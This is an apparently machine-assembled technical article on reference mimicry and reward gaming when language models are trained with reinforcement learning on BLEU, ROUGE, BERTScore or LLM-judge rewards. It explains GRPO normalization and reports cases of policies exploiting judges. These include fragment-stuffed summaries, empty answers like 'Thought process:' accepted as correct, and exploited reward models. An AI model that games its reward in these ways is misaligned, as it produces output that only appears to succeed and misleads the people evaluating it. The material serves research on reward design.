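# Reference mimicry in reinforcement learning from reference-based rewards and LLM judges

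## Rewards computed from a reference answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of existing text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

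One way to compute a reward is to compare the model's answer with a reference answer, which is a stored answer to the same prompt. The model in training does not see the reference when it answers and receives only the score. A person or a stronger language model may have written the reference. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) drew its training prompts from a pool of 50,000, in which people had written 45.2% of the references and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest.

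Training a model on such rewards may lead to reference mimicry, where the model adopts the phrasing, structure and length of the references because these raise its score, without becoming correct more often. The risk depends on how the training works and on what the score compares.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it samples for a training prompt is called a rollout. In each training step, the policy samples several rollouts for every prompt in a batch, the reward function scores them, and the update changes the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely. The next step starts from this slightly changed policy.

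A common update rule is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout only with the others for the same prompt. If a group of G rollouts has rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. Clipping limits how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used groups of 16.

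If four rollouts score 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.20, their mean is 0.14 and their standard deviation is about 0.037, so the advantages are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Multiplying all four rewards by ten would not change the advantages. Small differences in reward therefore produce full-sized updates. This matters for mimicry because, if all four answers are equally correct and differ only in wording, a reward that is sensitive to wording will still push the policy towards one of them. A reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong gives no push in that case, because all four rewards are equal. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer.

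Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If an answer scores well because it contains the right fact, the update also reinforces its headings and opening phrase.

Many runs add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the model from which training begins. The penalty is a coefficient β times an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a token to which the policy gives probability π and the starting model π₀, the estimate in *DeepSeekMath* is

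$$\frac{\pi_0}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi} - 1$$

This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001.

Papers usually call the model in this penalty the "reference model". It is a frozen copy of the policy from an earlier moment, most often the start of training, and is unrelated to the reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1*, however, replaced the copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty can conflict with a reward for similarity to the reference answer, because it keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour while the reward moves it towards the reference answer's style. Some recent work, including *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025), omits the penalty to encourage exploration. Nothing in the objective then keeps the policy's style close to its starting point.

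Researchers often compare against two other training methods that use reference answers or preferences without this loop. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) directly trains the model to copy the wording of reference answers. Given the prompt and the first part of a reference, each update raises the probability of the reference's next token. SFT uses no sampling or reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, all the pairs come from the model as it was before DPO training. GRPO scores new rollouts from the current policy at every step, which gives the policy more chances to find an answer that scores higher than it should and then repeat it.

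### Scores for overlap and similarity

The oldest rewards of this kind began as tools for evaluating machine translation and summaries. BLEU is the best known. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, gave its premise as the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to professional human translations. BLEU measures closeness by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, usually for n from 1 to 4:

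$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here p_n is the n-gram precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so an answer gains nothing by repeating a matching word. The weights w_n are normally equal, which makes the second factor a geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty, with c the length of the answer and r the length of the reference. For an answer half as long as the reference, BP multiplies the score by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Long answers get no separate penalty, but unmatched words lower the precisions.

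A translation identical to a reference gets a BLEU score of 1, and one that shares no words with any reference scores 0, however fluent it is. Papineni said that to score high, a translation must match the references in length, word choice and word order. This was reasonable for measuring performance over a whole test set, where matches add up across many sentences and no system had trained on the score. Reinforcement learning instead applies the formula to single rollouts. One answer may easily share no four-word sequence with its reference, which would make the whole score zero, so Chang and colleagues smoothed the counts.

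*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the sentence with more word overlap is further from the reference in meaning. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. The first matches the reference on two of its five words and one of its four adjacent word pairs, while the second matches only on "cars".

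Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure recall, the share of the reference's single words or adjacent word pairs, respectively, that appear in the answer. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing by the length of the answer gives precision. Recall alone does not penalize length, because adding words to the end of an answer never reduces it. Many implementations therefore report an F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

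Like BLEU, ROUGE-L measures word overlap rather than meaning. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", the sentence "few people like foreign cars" states nearly the opposite but contains the whole reference in order. Its recall is therefore 1, its precision 4/5 and its F-score 0.89. The paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" has an F-score of 0.25.

BERTScore was Zhang and colleagues' answer to the problem of paraphrase. It uses BERT, a language model that turns each token into a vector (an embedding) that reflects the token's meaning in its context. The score pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With reference tokens x_i and answer tokens y_j, all scaled to length 1,

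$$R = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_i \max_j \, x_i^\top y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_j \max_i \, x_i^\top y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

BERTScore can give an answer credit for "imported" where the reference has "foreign". Zhang and colleagues found that it agreed better with human judgements of translations and image captions than earlier metrics did. However, it still measures similarity to the reference. If an answer makes a true and useful point that the reference lacks, the tokens of that point have no close match, so precision tends to fall, as it would for a false point.

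BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore can all serve directly as GRPO rewards. Chang and colleagues used BLEU, and *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Earlier attempts to train on n-gram scores had led to unstable training and degraded text.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also compare answers with the reference. An LLM judge receives a prompt, one or more answers and instructions, and returns a verdict. It is a reference-guided judge if its input also includes a reference answer. There are two kinds of reference-guided judge, which use the reference quite differently.

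A match-checking judge decides only whether the final answer agrees with the reference. A simple program often does this instead. In the mathematics training of *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compared the contents with the known result. Such rules can reject a correct answer written in another form, such as "one half" for 0.5, or a sentence where the reference has a name. The judge reads both answers and returns yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. In principle, the wording of the explanation around the final answer does not affect the reward.

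A grading judge rates or ranks whole answers, using the reference as a guide to what a good answer looks like. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed three ways to set up a judge: scoring a single answer, comparing two answers, and "reference-guided grading", with marking math problems as the example. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended reference-guided grading to open-ended instructions, which can have many different good answers.

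Shi and colleagues wrote two main prompts for a judge choosing between two answers. In RefEval, they present the reference as effective and factually correct. They tell the judge to check facts against it, consider how closely each answer matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it, which puts answers that say more than the reference at a disadvantage. In RefMatch, they tell the judge to act mainly as a matcher of meaning and style: "Your goal is to determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference." Similarity in style is therefore an explicit criterion in RefMatch, rather than one consideration among several as in RefEval. In their training experiments, Shi and colleagues first ran SFT on references from DeepSeek-V3, then DPO on preferences from the model in training, which judged its own answers using references.

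Judges are shown a reference because they make predictable mistakes without one. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and had GPT-4 pad each with a rephrased copy of its own list, which added no information. Two of the three judges they tested, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Among newer judges, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three models favoured longer answers, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A confident tone can also win credit for wrong content, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). And a judge that does not know the right answer has little to check a plausible wrong one against. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 accept wrong solutions even to elementary problems that it solved correctly when asked separately. On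 ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, it passed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3. Shi and colleagues also measured better accuracy with references on open-ended tasks.

These results come from fixed sets of answers. Shi and colleagues measured a judge's accuracy by counting how often it chose the same answer as human annotators from existing pairs. Nobody had written those answers to score well with that judge. During training, however, each update moves the policy towards whatever the judge scored highly in the last round, so after a thousand steps its answers may be unlike any in the test set.

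GRPO can strongly reinforce answers that exploit a judge's error, even when the error barely affects the judge's measured accuracy. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts some odd kind of answer that almost never occurs in the test set. If one rollout in a training group of 16 is of that kind and gets a reward of 1, while the other fifteen fail and get 0, its advantage is about +3.9 and theirs is about −0.26 each. The update reinforces such an answer more strongly the rarer it is in its group.

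Policies have exploited learned reward models, which are trained on examples of human or machine preference and usually score answers without seeing a reference. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided such models for reasoning tasks because the policy exploited them in long training runs, and in its final stage of 1,700 steps it used preference rewards only for the last 400. A reference leaves less room for this kind of exploitation because the judge can compare each answer against it. However, the policy can then learn to copy whatever features of the reference the judge responds to besides its correctness.

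## What counts as mimicking a reference

A policy that trains on reference answers will usually end up somewhat like them. Correct answers to a factual question tend to share names, dates and technical terms, so a policy that gets more questions right will also share more words with the references, whatever its reward. Reference mimicry is the part of this likeness that the policy learns because it earns reward, and that no gain in correctness explains. A training run shows it when three conditions hold together:

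1. Of two equally correct answers, the one that resembles the reference more tends to get the higher reward.
2. During training, the policy's answers move towards the references in wording, structure, format or length.
3. Independent checks of correctness do not improve to match.

Each condition can hold without the others. A judge may give extra credit for headings like those in the reference, but if the policy never writes a heading, no rollout gets that credit and training cannot reinforce them. A policy's outputs may also become more like the references under a reward that ignores style, because they now answer the question instead of rambling.

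One standard for "to match" is whether, on prompts the policy answered correctly both before and after training, the later answers resemble the references more. If they do, correctness cannot explain the extra resemblance. Otherwise, average resemblance rose only because the policy was right more often. One run can show both a real gain in accuracy and some mimicry, so it is best to report them together.

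An independent check might be an answer key that wasn't used in the reward, a program that runs the policy's code, or human graders who don't see the reference. A second LLM judge is a weaker check because it may reward the same stylistic features as the first.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks when a bridge opened, and the reference is "The bridge opened to traffic in 1937." The policy samples three answers.

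| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-1 F-score | Match-checking judge | Grading judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened to traffic in 1936. | No | 0.86 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Cars first crossed it in 1937. | Yes | 0.31 | 1 | 0.979 |
| The bridge opened in 1937. | Yes | 0.83 | 1 | 0.995 |

The wrong answer has seven words and shares six of them with the seven-word reference, so its F-score is 6/7, or 0.86. The answer about cars shares only "in" and "1937". With ROUGE-1 as the reward, GRPO would give the wrong answer an advantage of +0.75, the answer about cars −1.41 and the other correct answer +0.66. The update would favour the wrong date most and make the answer about cars less probable, even though it is correct.

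A match-checking judge compares the years, so it ranks the first two answers in the opposite order. It gives both correct answers the same score, however closely each resembles the reference.

The grading judge in the last column is invented. It gives 0.97 for correctness, plus 0.03 times the answer's ROUGE-1 score, which stands in here for resemblance to the reference. Wrong answers score at most 0.03 and correct ones at least 0.97, so the judge would make no errors on the usual test, which pairs right answers with wrong ones. It still scores "The bridge opened in 1937" 0.016 higher than the equally correct answer about cars.

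### How GRPO magnifies a small preference

While the wrong answer is in the group, that 0.016 difference hardly matters. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.41, and the correct ones get +0.69 and +0.72. If the policy stops making the mistake and samples only the two correct answers, their mean reward is 0.987 and the standard deviation is 0.008, so their advantages are −1 and +1. The update then penalizes a correct answer for its wording as strongly as it would penalize a wrong answer.

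Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which makes the advantages ±0.71 however large the difference is.

Larger groups behave in the same way. If every rollout is correct, rollout i has the reward c + λs_i, where c is the score for correctness, s_i is the resemblance and λ is the weight that the judge gives to resemblance. Its advantage is

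$$A_i = \frac{\lambda (s_i - \text{mean}(s))}{\lambda \, \text{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

The weight λ cancels, so a judge that gives resemblance a weight of 0.001 produces the same update on this group as one that gives it a weight of 0.3.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) derived the same cancellation for groups in which every rollout fails, and tested it on agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. Besides the reward for finishing a task, the agents got a small reward for how well they predicted their next observation, with a weight of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9, with no trend across the weights, and the agents in all three runs ended up completing at most 1% of their tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the baseline. Although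 the extra reward did not involve reference answers, the algebra applies to any small term that varies while the main reward stays constant. It no longer applies when something else varies more than the small term.

Groups with only correct answers become common as a policy improves. If each rollout is independently correct with probability p, a group of eight is entirely correct with probability p⁸, which is 0.4% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99. A preference for resemblance that made no visible difference early in training can therefore supply most of the signal later, and this happens first on easy prompts. Very hard prompts carry a similar risk because the rollouts in a group may all be wrong. If the judge gives wrong answers some credit for resemblance, as the invented judge does, the closest copy of the reference then gets the highest advantage.

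Real judges also give equally good answers slightly different scores for no particular reason, and GRPO magnifies this noise too. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), the variance of the rewards within a group could fall to about 0.00001, normalization turned the remaining differences into more or less random advantages, and training failed. Random differences tend to cancel over many groups, but a preference for resemblance doesn't, because it shifts the advantages in the same direction every time.

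The obvious fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this in a variant called Dr. GRPO, because the division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Without it, the advantages for the two correct bridge answers shrink to about ±0.008, while a group made up of the wrong answer and the answer about cars gets ±0.48. The preference for one wording remains, but a difference in correctness now counts about sixty times as much as a difference in wording, where before the two counted equally.

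Some evidence suggests that dropping the division helps when rewards are graded. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a learned reward model, without references. Dropping the division raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. In mathematics, where the reward was either 1 or 0, the division made little difference.

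Other variants help less with this problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes DAPO as discarding groups whose scores have zero standard deviation. DAPO therefore removes every all-correct group when the judge checks for a match, but keeps those groups when the judge grades answers, because their scores differ slightly.

*TreeRPO* (2025) notes that GRPO gives the rewards 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 1. It proposes dividing by μ(1 − μ) instead of the standard deviation, where μ is the mean reward, which reduces the advantages in that example from ±1 to ±0.04. But the two correct bridge answers have a mean reward close to 1, so the divisor is only 0.013 and their advantages are still ±0.62.

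### What a policy can copy without seeing the reference

If a prompt is repeated many times in training, the policy can sample different wordings, shift toward those that score well, and gradually approach the reference sentence. This kind of memorization needs repetition. Chang and colleagues made a single pass over 5,000 prompts with eight rollouts for each, so it had little opportunity to occur.

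On a new prompt, the policy can apply only habits that many references shared. It may have learned their typical length, how they open, when they use headings and lists, and which words they use often. These habits can depend on the type of prompt. For example, responses may put code first for programming questions and use plain prose for history. A search for mimicry on new prompts should measure these habits. Long word sequences shared with one particular reference suggest memorization, or that the model saw the text before this training began.

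*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that treats the content and style of a reference separately. For content, a language model lists the reference's key points and picks out short keywords for each. The keywords together make up about 15% of the reference. For style, the model writes small programs that check properties such as length and markdown formatting. The reward is the average of the two scores.

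The style score rewards resemblance to the reference by design, and even the content score depends partly on wording. The program looks for exact matches to keywords from the reference, so a synonym earns nothing unless it is also on the list. The content score also compares the order of the keywords, so an answer with the same facts in a different order can lose credit.

### Effects that look like mimicry

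A policy can learn the content of its references. If it used to give the wrong year for a bridge and now gives the right one, its answers share more words with the reference, but they are also more accurate.

SFT also makes a model resemble the references, but no reward selects the style. The difference matters most when a run starts with SFT on the same references, as in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. The starting model then already resembles the references, so only resemblance gained after SFT can count as mimicry learned from the reward.

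Overlap gaming raises the score with text that no good reference would contain. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name emotions in its own words and scored them against a reference list. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalized and each added another chance of a match. The model wrote long lists of emotions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for critiques that covered the points in human critiques, and the model produced far too many critiques. A version that balanced precision and recall worked for longer, but late in training the model repeated identical critiques. In both projects, the score rose while the text became less like the human examples in length and readability, whereas mimicry would have made it more like them.

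Empty-answer exploits look even less like a reference. Some match-checking judges accept a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) showed that policies can learn to write nothing else.

Habits of the starting model are the easiest to mistake for mimicry. After Chang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on BLEU, the 3-billion-parameter model opened 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!" and the 7-billion-parameter model opened 27.1% that way. The phrase was rare before training, but its increase is not evidence of mimicry, since fewer than 1% of the references contain it. In this respect, the models became less like the references. BLEU did not directly reward this change, because an unmatched word slightly lowers precision.

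Chang and colleagues trained the same Qwen models with a reward model that was given no reference, and the models opened 70.6% and 35.2% of their responses with "Sure!" Their Llama models rarely used either phrase under any training method. They concluded that GRPO had probably amplified a tendency from Qwen's pretraining.

Work by Liu and colleagues makes this plausible. They gave 500 mathematics questions to base models, which have had no training as assistants. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question, even though the prompts had none of the formatting that usually marks a text as a conversation. The researchers suspect that the pretraining data included question-and-answer text. If "Certainly!" tends to introduce a reply that addresses the request, GRPO will reinforce the word along with the rest of the reply, because every token gets the same advantage. It is unclear why BLEU led to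 one phrase and the reward model to the other, and it could be chance. The reward-model runs are still useful because they show which changes occur without a reference.

### Hard cases

The definition must distinguish resembling the reference from being correct, which is hard in some tasks. If the policy must reply with only a number and the reference is "1937", every correct answer is identical to the reference, so the policy cannot mimic the reference beyond answering correctly.

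It is less clear what counts as mimicry when the answer is a word or short phrase. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about the foundations of early literacy, tells its judge to accept differences in capitalization, hyphenation and spacing, but not synonyms. During development, its designers noticed that many models consistently gave a valid synonym missing from the list of expected answers. Rejecting synonyms is part of checking correctness when a question asks for a particular technical term. But if the synonym is just as good, a policy trained against this judge would learn the listed word only because it was listed, which would be mimicry of a single word.

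In translation, closeness to a professional's version is part of what people mean by quality, and Papineni built BLEU on that idea. But *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) discusses "translationese" in professional translations, the simple language of translated text, which tends to keep the order of the original. A system that learns translationese resembles the references more without translating better. Human ratings of meaning and fluency, made without the reference, can show whether a system translates better or only resembles the references more.

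Whatever the task asks for should count as correctness, so if a user requests a formal letter, a formal tone is part of a correct answer. *AI University* (2025), which built a learning assistant for an engineering course, included a judge that compared answers with a professor's on only three things: vocabulary, the order of ideas and the choice of examples. High resemblance is success if the goal is an assistant that explains things as this professor does, but it is only a proxy if the goal is for students to understand the subject, where the independent check is how well the students do. The RefMatch prompt of Shi and colleagues is easier to classify because it has the judge match the style of the reference even when the user asked for no particular style, so resemblance earns reward for its own sake.

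### The rewritten-reference test

An experimenter can separate the effect of a reference's style from that of its facts by writing every reference in two styles with the same facts. The experimenter then checks whether the judge's scores and the trained policies change with the style.

The test of the judge needs no training. It takes two correct answers to each prompt, a in style A and b in style B, and scores both against each version of the reference. If J(a | A) is the score of answer a when the judge sees reference A, the effect of matching styles is

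$$D = [J(a \mid A) - J(a \mid B)] - [J(b \mid A) - J(b \mid B)]$$

D is about zero for a judge that uses only the facts. It is also about zero for a judge that always favours style A, because that preference raises both scores of answer a equally and cancels within the first bracket. D is positive when answers score higher because they share the reference's style.

In the bridge example, let reference A be the original sentence and reference B be "Cars first crossed the bridge in 1937." When the reference is A, ROUGE-1 scores "The bridge opened in 1937" at 0.83 and "Cars first crossed it in 1937" at 0.31. When the reference is B, the first sentence scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.77, so their order reverses. D is 0.63. For the invented grading judge, D is 0.019. Detecting a D that small in a noisy judge would take many prompts, but it would be enough to decide the advantages in a group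 where every response is correct.

The second part of the test trains two policies from the same starting model with the same prompts and judge, but one uses the A references and the other uses the B references. Both then answer new prompts. If their styles differ in the same direction as their references, the references caused the difference. A change that appears in both policies, as "Certainly!" might, must have another cause. Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how far two policies drift apart by chance. Because both sets of references contain the same facts, the two policies should be about equally accurate, and comparing each with the starting model shows how much correctness improved.

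Keeping the facts the same is the hard part. A brief style leaves out details that a long one includes, so length is harder to test this way than prose against bullet points. Rewriting can also introduce errors. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), linguists paraphrased reference translations as much as possible, and human raters rated the results slightly less accurate than the originals. Part of the drop may come from the rating itself, since a translation that follows the order of the source is easier to check.

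The closest precedent is a study of English-to-German news translation by Freitag and colleagues. They developed the same system twice, choosing its components once by BLEU against standard references and once by BLEU against paraphrased ones. The version developed with paraphrases scored lower on standard references, at 39.8 BLEU against 45.0. But professional linguists rated its quality higher, at 4.72 against 4.27 on a scale up to 6, and preferred it for fluency in 63.8% of comparisons, against 27.2% for the other version.

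Combining the predictions of four models raised BLEU by up to 1.9 points on standard references but lowered it by 0.3 points on paraphrased ones, perhaps because averaging several models favours common phrasing. Only the version of the system developed on standard references kept this step.

This involved choosing among designs by their scores, without reinforcement learning, so it shows that the style of references can influence development but not how strongly GRPO would respond to it. Chang and colleagues ran GRPO with references from several models, but those references differed in content and length as well as style.

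## Early reinforcement learning on BLEU, ROUGE and learned metrics

Researchers used BLEU and ROUGE as rewards for training text generators for years before GRPO existed. Their models were small by current standards and each did a single task, such as translation or summarization, but the training used the same loop of sampling outputs, scoring them and updating the model. In several of these projects, people also rated the outputs, which gives an independent check on whether the higher scores reflected better text.

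### Why researchers trained on the metric

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) gave two reasons for going beyond supervised training. One, which they called exposure bias, is that a model in supervised training predicts each word from the reference's earlier words, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. When it later generates text on its own, a wrong word puts it in a context unlike those it trained on, and errors can accumulate.

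The other reason was that SFT trains a model to predict single words, while researchers compared finished systems by BLEU or ROUGE. Ordinary gradient methods cannot maximize these metrics directly, because word counts are not differentiable. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, avoids the problem because it needs only the score of a sampled output.

REINFORCE did not work when training started from a randomly initialized model. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word headlines, and an untrained model almost never samples one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore developed MIXER, which starts with supervised training alone. REINFORCE is then used to train the last two or three words on the score of the whole output, while the supervised objective still covers the earlier words. Each later stage extends REINFORCE two or three words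 earlier, until it covers the entire sentence.

Each MIXER model was trained on the same metric used to evaluate it. Compared with supervised training, MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on news headlines from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16.

The headline model trained on ROUGE-2 had a BLEU score of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the supervised model and 9.32 for a model trained on BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues took this as a reason to train on whichever metric the test would use. But training on ROUGE-2 had raised the ROUGE-2 score by a quarter while lowering BLEU, computed from the same references, by more than a quarter. This may be partly because their ROUGE-2 measured only recall, which does not penalize extra words. They reported no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the headlines improved.

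### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, did collect human ratings, and for longer outputs. They trained on 287,113 news articles and their summaries from the CNN/Daily Mail data set. The articles averaged 632 tokens and the summaries 53. After supervised training, they trained the resulting model further in two ways.

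One used only reinforcement learning, with the ROUGE-L F-score as the reward r. For each article x, the model wrote one summary yˢ by sampling and another, ŷ, by taking the most probable token at every step. The loss was

$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \ldots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

Minimizing this loss makes the sampled summary more probable if it scores higher than ŷ, and less probable if it scores lower. The score of ŷ serves as the baseline, as the group's mean reward does in GRPO.

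Paulus and colleagues expected that a model could raise ROUGE without writing better summaries, so their other version kept the supervised loss L_ml on the reference summaries:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1 - \gamma) L_{ml}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The weight on the supervised loss is tiny partly because γ compensates for a difference in scale between the two losses. L_rl multiplies the log-probabilities by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is usually a small fraction, while L_ml does not scale them.

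The human evaluation used 100 randomly chosen test articles. Five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). The workers saw the article, the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
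|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the lowest human ratings on both scales. The mixed objective kept about half of the ROUGE-1 gain and got the best human ratings.

The most common fault in the ROUGE-only summaries was a series of short, broken sentences towards the end. One summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's.

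The formula for the F-score suggests why such fragments can pay. If m words match, and the summary and reference have a and b words, then F = 2m/(a + b). Suppose the model adds one more word, which matches with probability q. The expected score rises when

$$\frac{2(m + q)}{a + b + 1} > \frac{2m}{a + b}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{m}{a + b} = \frac{F}{2}$$

At an F-score of 0.39, roughly the ROUGE-only model's average, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a one in five chance of matching the reference. For ROUGE-L, the match must also come later in the reference than the words already matched. Common words such as "in" and "and" may often be likely enough to match, and ROUGE has no penalty for an unfinished sentence. When Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often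 stopped abruptly.

This is overlap gaming rather than reference mimicry. The reference summaries are readable, so a model that had learned their style would not end a summary on "And." Adding the supervised loss, which trains the model to reproduce the references' wording, also made the summaries easier to read. If mimicry were the problem, that loss would be expected to make it worse.

Neither scale measured factual accuracy, however. The mixed model's summary of the same article called Button someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", although he had failed to start the only Bahrain race in the story. The ratings are therefore an independent check on quality but only a weak check on correctness.

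*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) reported a larger drop in readability with a different summarization model. Training on ROUGE-L raised that score from 37.44 to 41.60 and ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62. Three English speakers rated the summaries of 50 articles. Average readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 and relevance from 5.82 to 5.48, while the human-written references scored 7.27 for readability and 7.4 for relevance. The trained model's summaries often began sensibly but became meaningless as they grew longer.

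ROUGE-2 fell in the same run, from 17.78 to 16.30. Since only ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, the model seems to have produced more of the reference's words in the right order but fewer of its exact phrases, which is hard to describe as copying the reference's style. Scialom and colleagues say all their reinforcement learning runs used a mixed objective, so adding a supervised loss does not guarantee readable text.

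They got better results by making ROUGE-L only one part of the reward. The other parts, which needed no reference summary, came from a question-answering model that tried to answer questions about the article from the summary alone. These parts measured how well the model's answers matched the right ones and how much probability it gave to the right answer. With weights fitted to human ratings, readability was 6.96 and relevance was 6.21. With equal weights, which gave ROUGE-L a larger share of the reward, readability fell to 5.94 and relevance was 6.34.

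### Why a useful metric made a poor reward

Like BLEU, ROUGE works better for comparing systems over many texts than for scoring single outputs, as reinforcement learning requires. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured how informative ROUGE scores are for single summaries, using human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one human-written summary and four from automatic systems, and five workers rated each summary from −1 to 1.

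The human ratings had a rank correlation of between 0.26 and 0.29 with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of the five summaries for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L scores marked as good met this standard, and the scores missed 57% of the good summaries.

Böhm and colleagues also compared meaning instead of words, scoring summaries by the similarity of their BERT embeddings to those of the reference. This helped only a little, and precision and recall were still 44% and 48%, so counting words is only part of the problem. Each article had a single reference, and a good summary may include different information.

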